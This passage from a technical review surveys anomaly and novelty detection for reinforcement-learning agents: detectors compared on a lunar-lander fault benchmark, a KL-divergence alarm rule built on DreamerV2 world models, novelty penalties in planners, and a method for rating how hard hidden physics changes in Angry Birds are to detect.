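Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose two readings usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The method assumes that normal observations form a roughly elliptical cloud, and it needs a good estimate of Σ.

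The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) learns the transition dynamics from normal flights. Each of its neural networks takes the current state and action and returns a probability distribution over the next state. The detector draws several samples from each network and compares them with the state s′ that actually follows:

z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖², with the minimum over all samples ŝ.

Taking the minimum across samples allows for more than one normal outcome. If a leg sometimes bounces on contact and sometimes doesn't, one sample near the actual outcome is enough for a low score. PEDM's main weakness is that it needs an accurate model of the dynamics. It predicts the readings directly, whereas some other detectors use the latent states of a world model.

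Ensemble disagreement also trains M models to predict the next state, but it measures how much their predictions differ from one another:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where ŝₘ is the prediction of model m, s̄ is the average prediction, and the sum runs over the models. If three models predict a tilt of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the score is about 0.0003, whether the craft's tilt turns out to be 0.12 or 0.5. Models tend to disagree where they had little training data, so the score can reveal unfamiliar states. If an engine loses power in the middle of a familiar descent, however, the models may all agree on the same wrong prediction.

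Cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up evidence over time. It monitors a single quantity e, such as a prediction error, whose normal average is ν:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k).

The slack k prevents small fluctuations from accumulating. Suppose that ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the errors are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. The first two steps would each lower the sum by 0.5, but it can't go below zero. Each later step adds 1.5, so the sums are 0, 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the alarm is raised on the third changed step. After a single error of 3, the sum would rise to 1.5 and then return to zero. CUSUM therefore suits lasting changes better than brief ones, but it can miss a lasting change that is smaller than the slack, such as a rise in the errors from 1 to 1.4, which would leave the sum at zero.

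The other four detectors are simpler to describe:

- Time-series features are statistics of a short window of recent readings, such as their average, spread and slope, which the detector compares with those of normal flights.
- An autoencoder compresses an observation and reconstructs it, and its score is the reconstruction error. It can sometimes reconstruct abnormal data too well.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) gives a high score to an observation with few normal observations nearby. It works less well as the number of readings grows.
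- Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar stretches of flight move apart, and is sensitive to noise.

### Why scores need a comparison at the same time

Scores also change during a normal flight, because the craft descends, slows down and touches the ground. A detector whose score tends to rise towards the end will score higher after step 166 than before it, even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by labelling the later part of normal flights as faulty. Lyapunov divergence separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.812, and five other detectors, including PEDM, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

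The main results therefore compare scores at matched times, such as step 300 of a faulty flight and step 300 of a normal flight that began from the same random seed. Matching the times lowered the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874. For live faults, the two flights may have diverged by step 300, so the comparison includes the later consequences of the fault. This comparison is useful only for evaluating detectors, because a craft in operation has no matching fault-free flight.

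### Which detectors worked, and on which faults

The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. The false positive rate is the share of normal steps on which the detector raises an alarm when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set using only normal flights. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

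| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate (steps) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| KDE | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

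PEDM has the best AUROC and the longest delay. Its alarm threshold is the highest score of any step in a held-out set of normal data. For example, normal scores might average 3 but occasionally reach 10, and a fault might raise the average to 6. Faulty steps would then usually score higher than normal ones, which gives a good AUROC, but few would score above 10 and trigger the alarm.

The averages also hide large differences between faults. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault.

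| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Recording | KDE | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
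| Stuck actuator | Live flight | KDE | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The first four faults are easy to detect because they change the readings themselves. Noise and shuffling make the readings jump from one step to the next, which immediately changes the statistics of a short window. A regime switch moves the readings to values that were rare or absent in normal flights, so KDE gives them a high score.

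KDE also ranked first for the stuck actuator, but it detected the fault only through its consequences, as the wrong engine soon pushes the craft into unfamiliar states. The data contain the action the policy commanded but not the one the craft carried out, so no detector could compare the two.

Delayed observations are harder to detect because each is a real observation from a normal flight, and they arrive in the right order. The only sign of the fault is that the recorded actions no longer fit the recorded states. The same researchers' next study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), supports this explanation. On delayed observations in LunarLander, a detector that used successive states but not actions had an AUROC of 0.517, while PEDM, which uses both, reached 0.733. Even PEDM gets only a weak signal, probably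 because the craft's state changes only slightly in a few steps and the same action often remains plausible.

Action-conditioned dynamics were the hardest fault, and PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. One reason may be that the test counts every step after the fault begins as faulty, even if the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the policy used the main engine on 20% of steps, a detector that recognised all of those steps and was at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues excluded this fault from LunarLander because, for at least one policy, the relevant action occurred on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps.

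Fault size also affected detection. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when dynamics scaling multiplied each change in state by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the multiplier was 1.15. CUSUM should have suited gradual drift, but surprisingly it did not rank first there. It was one of the detectors that separated the early and late parts of normal flights, which may be because a normal landing is itself a sustained change.

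The detector with the best AUROC may be the wrong choice in practice. On dynamics scaling, the detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, only slightly below PEDM's, but it raised the alarm after 27 steps, while PEDM took 297. Much of this difference comes from the threshold. In the later study, where nearly all detectors raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, though on a different mix of faults and environments. But a 5% rate produces about 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step flight, so some of the early detections could be coincidences.

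### From recurrent predictors to time-series statistics

Danesh and Fern had already compared prediction-based detectors in seven environments, including LunarLander. Their recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) has a memory of earlier observations and samples possible next observations. Five networks draw eight samples each, and the score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual observation. CUSUM then turns the scores into an alarm. Danesh and Fern excluded faults that made the agent fail almost immediately, because these are trivial to detect.

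In LunarLander, RIQN's AUROC was 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.82 for changes in the physics, such as wind or weaker engines. Detection took an average of 5.1 steps for sensor faults and 6.7 for physics changes, with false alarms on 7% and 8% of normal steps, respectively. Danesh and Fern considered false alarm rates of this size too high for practical use and called for reducing them by orders of magnitude. They compared steps before and after a fault within the same run, so ordinary changes during the run may have affected their AUROC values.

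In their experiments, the best prediction horizon also depended on the fault. Slow sensor drift was easier to detect when the network predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, because small errors had time to grow, while a sudden drop to zero was easier to detect with one-step predictions. Using five networks instead of one raised the average AUROC in LunarLander from 0.82 to 0.86. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that ensembles performed best of the three uncertainty methods they tested.

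Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that earlier tests relied too much on noise that is independent from one step to the next. A smudge on a camera lens produces similar errors over many steps. They modelled such errors as

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh random noise. With φ at 0.95, about 60% of an error remains after ten steps. One-step prediction can miss this kind of noise because it may barely affect the change from one step to the next.

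The detector, DEXTER, treats each reading as a time series and calculates many statistics over a short window. An isolation forest then splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to windows it can separate from the rest in a few splits. A variant called DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM rule to raise the alarm sooner.

DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each reading and window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced these to two. One is the average over the window, which responds to a shift in the general level. The other is a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

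s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and s and σ are adjustable constants. In 12 tests with correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in six, lower in five and the same in one. It did better in 10 of 12 tests where the noise affected the state itself. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

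Prediction still works better than these statistics for some kinds of noise. When Aljaafari and colleagues added severe random noise to the actions of a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.99, DEEDEE 0.65 and DEXTER 0.62. But for medium-strength sensor noise with one-step correlation on the cart and pole, PEDM came last with 0.60, behind DEEDEE with 0.96 and DEXTER with 0.89.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

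None of these detectors has a guarantee about its errors. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) sought one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* by combining a learned model of normal transitions with conformal prediction, a general method for setting thresholds. The model reconstructs each transition, and a large reconstruction error indicates that the transition would have been unlikely in training.

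Basic conformal prediction needs a set of normal scores that the developers did not use for training. Suppose there are 99 of them and the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any score distribution, even if the model is poor.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches a particular fault. If the model reconstructs faulty transitions as accurately as normal ones, the detector will miss most of them. Aljaafari and colleagues similarly object that the method is sensitive to errors in the model and the quality of its reconstructions. The argument about ranks also requires the new score to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Scores from successive steps of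 a flight may not meet this condition, because they can rise as the craft approaches the ground.

### Comparing forward and backward predictions

In their later study, Mittag and colleagues used a pair of models to try to separate abnormal transitions from those that are merely hard to predict. The forward model, q_f, gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model, q_r, gives the probability of the current state from the next state and the same action. Their detector, called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), calculates

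i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. The detector then measures how many standard deviations i_t is from its normal value at that step of the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Of 15 detectors tested in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each, ACTI had the highest average AUROC. It scored 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with PEDM's 222. However, a version of ACTI that used only the forward model had nearly the same AUROC (the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant) and raised its alarms 2.2 steps earlier on average. It was also slightly but significantly better on AUPRC, a measure of how many of a detector's alarms are correct as its threshold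 varies.

The reverse model therefore added nothing measurable, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. They suggest that the adjustment for each step of the episode may already correct for transitions that are hard to predict. At a medium fault severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, while the adjustment added 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps.

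### The limits of one environment and one policy

All the results in *OOD-RL-Bench* come from a single policy in LunarLander. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark, not as a general ranking of detectors. The later study supports this caution, because detectors' scores varied between environments. Time-series features had an average AUROC of 0.913 in LunarLander but only 0.698 in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm. PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.805 in a simplified version of the video game Breakout to 0.981 for a simulated humanoid.

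How a detector is tested can also affect conclusions about why it works. In a pilot with one policy and no matched times, giving a detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.010 with ten policies per environment and matched times.

The broader study still leaves the most difficult faults largely untested. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues checked whether they could control the severity of each fault, and only four of the nine faults passed in all six environments. Delayed observations and action-conditioned dynamics each failed in four environments. All the environments were simulations, and the researchers chose every fault in advance.

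## Detecting changed game rules with a learned world model

The detectors in the lunar lander experiments needed a threshold on their scores to raise an alarm. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that tuning a threshold requires some idea of how large a novelty will be, which nobody has if the novelty is unanticipated. The objection is weaker against conformal thresholds, which use only normal data, although somebody still has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead base their alarm rule on the agent's world model, a learned model that predicts the agent's next observation from its history and action. The rule compares the model's predictions with one another, so nobody has to set a threshold.

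### KL divergence

The rule uses KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes i. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent turns a key in a door, which either opens or stays shut. If P gives the door a 90% chance of opening and Q gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If Q instead gives the door a 1% chance of opening, the divergence rises to 3.82. The divergence also depends on the order of P and Q, so swapping them in the first example changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51.

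### A test with four predictions

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their test on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images and then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. The model works with a history h, which is a numerical summary of earlier steps; an image x, which is the current observation; and a latent state z, which is a compressed description of the current situation in 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

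The model predicts the latent state from the history alone, written p(z|h), and revises the prediction once the image arrives, written p(z|h,x). Training reduces the divergence between the two, so in a familiar environment the image should change the prediction very little. The test also needs two predictions made with an empty history, h0: one with the image, p(z|h0,x), and one without it, p(z|h0). An observation is normal if

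KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h0)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h0,x)].

The left side is the surprise, which measures how much the image changes the prediction the model made from the history. On the right, the divergence from p(z|h0) measures how far the model would be from its best-informed description with neither history nor image, and the divergence from p(z|h0,x) measures how far it would be with the image alone. Their difference is the improvement from the image alone. The agent raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds this improvement.

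The door can illustrate the test if the latent state has only two values, open and shut. The probabilities below are invented.

| Information used | Probability of "open" if the door opens | Probability of "open" if the door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| History only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image only | 0.85 | 0.15 |

If the door opens as usual, the surprise is 0.017. This is below the right side, which is 0.495 − 0.051 = 0.444, so the observation is normal. If the lock has changed and the door stays shut, the right side is still 0.444, because the image of a shut door is just as easy to interpret. But the model predicted an open door from the history, so the surprise is 1.994 and the agent raises an alarm.

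The agent can also raise an alarm because the model misinterprets an image. Suppose the door opens but has an unfamiliar pattern, and the model assigns "open" a probability of only 0.20 from the image alone. The image-only divergence rises to 1.342, and the right side falls to −0.847. The surprise can't be negative, so the agent raises an alarm however well the history predicted the result.

### What the derivation proves

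The algebra establishes less than the word "bound" suggests. Zollicoffer and colleagues prove that the right side equals the average of

log(p(z|h0,x)/p(z|h0)),

with z drawn from p(z|h,x). They call this the expected information gain from the image. They also prove that a negative right side always triggers an alarm, which follows directly from the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that the model is correct and that training has reduced the surprise to exactly zero. The test then only requires the information gain to be at least zero, but even a correct model doesn't ensure this for every image. Suppose two rooms are equally common overall, but a particular view comes from the first room 90% of the time. If the history shows that the agent is in the second room, the surprise is zero, but the image alone gives that room a probability of only 10%.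 The information gain is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so the agent raises an alarm although nothing has changed.

Surprise normally stays below the right side, but this is an empirical regularity. Early in MiniGrid training, the average surprise was above the right side, so the test would have classified every observation as novel. As the model learned, the average surprise came to be below the right side, and Zollicoffer and colleagues found the same order in trained Atari agents. They acknowledge that the test is an approximation with no strict guarantee, and that the properties of KL divergence could make surprise exceed the right side without any novelty.

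The rule also has an implicit threshold, the point where its two sides are equal. This threshold needs no tuning, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms cannot adjust it.

### The altered environments

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested 41 changes in three families of environments:

- **MiniGrid** is a set of small grid worlds. In the one they used, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The changes came from NovGrid, a collection of altered MiniGrid worlds, and included a door that no longer opens, a gap in lava around the goal, and reversed movement actions.
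- **Atari** changes came from HackAtari, which modifies the original games. In Freeway, for example, the cars become invisible, turn black or freeze. In Seaquest, gravity grows stronger or the player's oxygen becomes unlimited.
- **DeepMind Control** is a set of simulated bodies, including a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a quadruped. The RealWorldRL Suite provided changes such as longer limbs, stiffer joints, more friction and noisy images.

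Most of these changes are lasting, but the one in Kangaroo that suddenly moves the player to another floor may not be. If the rules stay the same afterwards, it is closer to an isolated anomaly.

They trained each agent in the normal environment, froze its policy and recorded 300 episodes with each change. They measured detection delay from the first step at which the agent could observe the change.

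They compared the KL bound with two methods that need tuning. One was RIQN, Danesh and Fern's ensemble of recurrent predictors, which uses CUSUM to raise the alarm. The other, PP-MARE, was their own. It converts the latent states predicted with and without the current image back into pictures, and averages the absolute difference over the N pixels:

(1/N) Σ |x̂_prior − x̂_posterior| ≤ λ.

Here x̂_prior is the picture based on the history alone, x̂_posterior also uses the current image, and λ is the alarm threshold. The best λ ranged from 0.5 in Freeway to 7 for the walker, which illustrates the tuning problem. Zollicoffer and colleagues say they developed both methods before choosing the Atari and DeepMind Control tests, so they could not have designed the methods around the changes in those tests.

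### False alarms, delays and AUROC

The KL bound had a false positive rate of at most 1% in every normal environment. PP-MARE reached 4% in the Atari game Boxing and 3% in MiniGrid. RIQN averaged 31% in Atari and 27.5% in DeepMind Control, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't say whether they count steps or episodes, but they recorded alarms at each step, so the rates are probably percentages of steps. If so, even a 1% rate means about one false alarm every 100 steps.

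The table shows some of the strongest and weakest results. Each cell gives the average delay in steps, followed by the AUROC.

| Change | KL bound | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: reversed movements | ≤ 0.01; 0.991 | 0.105; 0.962 | 2.34; 0.890 |
| MiniGrid: lava | 0.11; 0.732 | 0.17; 0.765 | ≤ 0.01; 0.760 |
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 2.33; ≥ 0.99 | 2.87; 0.938 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.708 | 22.5; 0.605 | 347.5; 0.505 |
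| Seaquest: stronger gravity | 45.8; 0.949 | 24.1; 0.882 | 157.3; 0.390 |
| Cart and pole: heavier pole | 51.9; 0.799 | 45.4; 0.529 | 6.2; 0.915 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 17.6; 0.573 | 50.9; 0.407 | 2.7; 0.883 |
| Humanoid: strong image noise | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 258.5; 0.372 | 1.5; 0.982 |
| Quadruped: higher joint damping | 112.9; 0.507 | 52.9; 0.415 | 103.0; 0.489 |

The KL bound had or tied for the highest AUROC on 32 of the 41 changes, including all 12 in Atari. But Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated its AUROC from the surprise alone, so these figures show that surprise is a good novelty score, while only the delays and false positive rates test the complete rule.

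In DeepMind Control, RIQN raised the alarm sooner than the KL bound on 12 of 24 changes. Five of these were on the cart and pole, where its false positive rate was as high as 68%. A detector that raises alarms this often will usually raise one soon after a change by chance. RIQN may also be a weak baseline on images, since it raised far fewer false alarms in LunarLander, where its input was eight numbers instead of an image.

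False alarms explain only part of RIQN's advantage. RIQN also had a higher AUROC than the KL bound for weak noise on all four simulated bodies, perhaps because DreamerV2's compression removes small disturbances from the image before they affect the latent state.

All three methods failed when the damping in the quadruped's joints increased. The KL bound had an AUROC of 0.512 for the smaller increase and 0.507 for the larger one, both close to chance. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would take about 100 steps to raise one, so the KL bound's delays of 90 and 113 steps may be mostly coincidence. The agents received only images in these tests, and a quadruped with slightly stiffer joints may look much the same as before.

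Short delays can also be misleading when a change is present from the start of an episode, as with the longer limbs. If the history is empty, h equals h0 and the two sides of the test are equal, so a small disturbance could trigger an alarm. A detector that always raised an alarm on the first step would have almost no delay on these changes and few false positives per step. The KL bound did not always raise an alarm immediately, since it took about 50 steps to detect a heavier pole.

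The test requires little computation if the agent already has a world model. It ran about 500 times faster than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in DeepMind Control. It is harder to apply to other kinds of world model. With IRIS, a transformer-based model, the AUROC for detecting frozen cars in Freeway fell from 0.985 to 0.681, and the detection delay rose from almost zero to 13.4 steps. The diffusion model DIAMOND generates images directly and has no suitable latent state, so Zollicoffer and colleagues had to use PP-MARE instead.

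### The fake goal

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran another MiniGrid experiment to test whether the alarms came from the change itself. They disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer completed the task, and counted only interactions with this fake goal as novel. The KL bound classified steps with an accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-MARE and 0.21 for RIQN.

Many of the alarms occurred when the agent saw the door from the other side. During training, it always started on the left, went through the door and finished at the goal on the right. It had no reason to turn round, so its world model had almost no data on that side of the door. When the goal stopped working, the episode continued and the agent met views that had always been possible but that it had never explored. Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained an agent from both sides of the door, and accuracy rose to 0.91.

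Whether the original alarms were errors depends on the definition of novelty. Under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, they were errors because the door was the same in both environments. Under Boult and colleagues' definition, the back of the door could be a novelty because the agent had never encountered anything like it. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the alarms technically correct but not always what a user intends, and do not settle the question.

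The purpose of the alarm matters more in practice. If it is meant to stop a robot when its policy may be unreliable, stopping at an unexplored door is reasonable, since the policy has no experience there either. But an alarm meant to start a search for what has changed would direct that search to the door when the goal is what changed. The agent could repair its model of the door and still not know why the task no longer ended.

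The experiment also shows a limit of the low false positive rates, which Zollicoffer and colleagues measured while trained agents followed their usual routes. A real change can force an agent off its route, and the detector may then raise alarms about unchanged parts of the environment. Wider exploration during training reduces the problem, but the researchers knew which side of the door to add, and a developer preparing for unknown changes wouldn't know what to add.

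### Longer predictions and faulty sensors

A simpler approach is to set a threshold on the world model's prediction error. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to predict 16 steps ahead and averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and actual observations. The agent has to wait 16 steps to calculate the full error.

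Increasing gravity by 50% made a simulated walker fall to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. Tripling the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow raised the error from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the elbow fault would therefore have caused a false alarm.

Some changes were also indistinguishable from noise in the average error but visible in individual readings, so Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring readings separately or in groups. They warn that the error doesn't measure danger. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error rose sharply and then returned to its earlier level as the craft recovered, so an alarm would have signaled an isolated anomaly that the policy could handle.

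High surprise can also come from a broken sensor in an unchanged world. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested a remedy in simulated driving. With several sensors, their agent uses the combination that produces the least surprise. With only one, it rejects an image whose reconstruction error is five standard deviations from the normal average and relies on the world model's prediction instead. This kept driving scores higher than the other methods did under several kinds of corruption, but the single-sensor version again needs a threshold. After a real change, that version could also reject an accurate image of a new kind of obstacle because its reconstruction error is large, and then act on a prediction that lacks the obstacle.

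### Keeping a planner within its model's competence

Novelty scores can also help an agent before it acts. A planner uses a world model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences and chooses the sequence with the best predicted outcome. If the model is wrong about unfamiliar actions, the planner may choose a sequence because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, reports that planning success dropped sharply for most models after even mild visual changes. Its results suggest that these failures are due more to unfamiliar inputs than to the size of the prediction error.

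Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a penalty for unfamiliar predictions. They train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder, on the same images as the world model. The planner then minimises

L = L_g + w Σ L_r,

where L_g is the difference between the predicted final state and the goal, L_r is the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and w is the weight of the penalty. The planner samples action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

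In an invented example, one plan ends 1.0 from the goal with reconstruction errors that total 8, and another ends 1.5 from the goal with errors that total 1.5. Without the penalty, the planner chooses the first plan because it ends closer. If w is 0.25, adding w times the total error to each distance gives 3.0 and about 1.9, so the planner chooses the second, more familiar plan.

Jing and Boularias tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushed small particles or a rope, or moved a cloth. They deliberately trained the world models on little data, using 100 sequences of random actions for the particles and the cloth, and 1,000 for the rope. They measured the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, so lower values are better.

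| Task | No penalty | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Every weight improved the results for rope and cloth. For particles, the gains were small, and one weight made the results worse. Each figure is an average over only five scenes. The paper's main comparison uses the best weight for each task, chosen from these same results, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

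The penalty fails if a wrong prediction looks familiar. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, studied this problem with a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. Their training data contained no collisions, so near the obstacle it included only safe steering commands. The world model learned to respond too weakly to steering, and its prediction for a dangerous turn resembled its prediction for a safe one. Comparing predictions with past data therefore gave dangerous turns low novelty scores. Ensemble disagreement did not reliably solve this, because all the models could make the same error.

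They also proved when this must happen. Let d be the difference between a new command and a familiar one. Suppose that the true outcome changes by at least m for each unit of d, the predicted outcome changes by at most a smaller amount, L, and the novelty score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the prediction. Let ε be the prediction error for the familiar command and γ the gap between its score and the alarm threshold. Within the range where these limits hold, the detector accepts every command with

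(E + ε)/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(KL),

even though its prediction error exceeds E. For instance, if m and K are 1, L is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.2, the detector accepts every command with d between 0.5 and 2, although each has an error above 0.4. Yu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to respond more strongly to commands in situations where it has plenty of data. This improved detection and made planning safer in their simulations and in navigation by a real robot.

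Jing and Boularias's penalty likewise uses only predicted states, so it could have this weakness. It would also miss a rule that changed after training. If the rope became heavier, the model would still predict the movements of the old rope, and the autoencoder would reconstruct those predictions easily. The KL bound needs the actual image, so it could detect such a change only after the robot had acted.

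Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states, the opposite of a novelty bonus. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead corrects the planner's trajectories and trains the world model further on them, so that the model becomes reliable in more situations. After a rule change, this kind of training could also update the model, whereas a penalty on unfamiliar states could steer the planner away from the experience it needs.

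## How hard a novelty is to notice: hidden physics changes in Angry Birds

An agent may miss a novelty because its detector is poor, or because nothing it did produced evidence of the change. A detection rate alone can't distinguish the two. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2023) address this by calculating in advance how hard a novelty is to notice. They consider objects that look normal but have a changed physical property, such as mass, friction or bounciness. An agent can't recognise such an object by sight, so it has to make the object move and check whether it moves as expected.

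The test environment is a research clone of Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. Structures made of wood, ice and stone often protect the pigs, and some levels contain platforms that never move or break. In the normal game, objects that look the same always have the same physical properties. A novel object looks like a normal one but has different physical properties. For example, a pig with increased bounciness can't be told apart from other pigs until it falls and bounces back up.

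The rating applies to a novelty in a particular level. A stone block with altered friction may be easy to notice at the front of one level but impossible to notice in another where no bird can reach or disturb it.

### An ideal player as the reference

Detection difficulty usually depends on the agent, so Pinto and colleagues base their rating on an imaginary player and need no data from real agents to calculate it. This player knows exactly how every normal object moves and notices any departure from that motion. The player plays an unfamiliar level once and can hit only one object at a time. Since real agents overlook things, they treat the rating as a lower bound on detection difficulty.

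An agent that detects a novelty in 40 of 100 levels has a detection rate of 40%, whether the ideal player could have noticed the novelty in all 100 levels or only 50. In the first case, the agent missed the novelty in 60% of the levels where it was noticeable, compared with 20% in the second.

### From a shot to a visible change

The method has three modules. The first finds the targets, which are objects that a bird can reach by at least one flight path from the slingshot without first crossing another object to their left. Platforms don't count because hitting them moves nothing. Pinto and colleagues also leave out changes to the birds, which a player can usually see after one shot.

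The second module works out which objects would move if a bird hit each target. It does this partly with an existing algorithm that counts an object as stable if its centre of mass lies above the base that supports it. Starting from the target, the algorithm applies this rule through the structure and lists everything that may fall.

A new algorithm handles sideways effects. It first checks whether the bird destroys the target, which happens if

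life − damage × √(k₁h + k₂) < 0.

Here life is the target's resistance, damage depends on the type of bird, and h is the height of the slingshot above the target. The square root approximates the bird's speed on impact, where k₁ is a constant set by experiment and k₂ reflects the bird's initial energy. A target that breaks doesn't push anything sideways. A target that survives flips over if its height-to-width ratio exceeds a threshold, and otherwise slides. A flipping object can hit anything inside a quarter circle to its right, with a radius equal to its height, while a sliding object can hit anything in its path up to a fixed distance. For instance, if the threshold were 2, a block 60 pixels tall and 20 wide would flip, since its ratio is 3, and could hit an object up to 60 pixels away. The algorithm considers only the nearest object within range, then applies the stability rule to find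 what else would fall.

The second module also determines whether the movement would reveal the novelty, which depends on the property that changed. Pinto and colleagues sort movements into nine cases and give the rules for friction and bounciness as examples.

| Movement of the novel object | Reveals changed friction | Reveals changed bounciness |
|---|---|---|
| A bird hits it and it breaks | No | No |
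| A bird hits it and it flips | No | Yes |
| A bird hits it and it slides | Yes | Yes |
| It falls without rotating | No | Yes |
| It falls while rotating | No | Yes |
| It slides and stops | Yes | Yes |
| It slides and then falls | Yes | Yes |
| It flips and stops | No | Yes |
| It flips and then falls | No | Yes |

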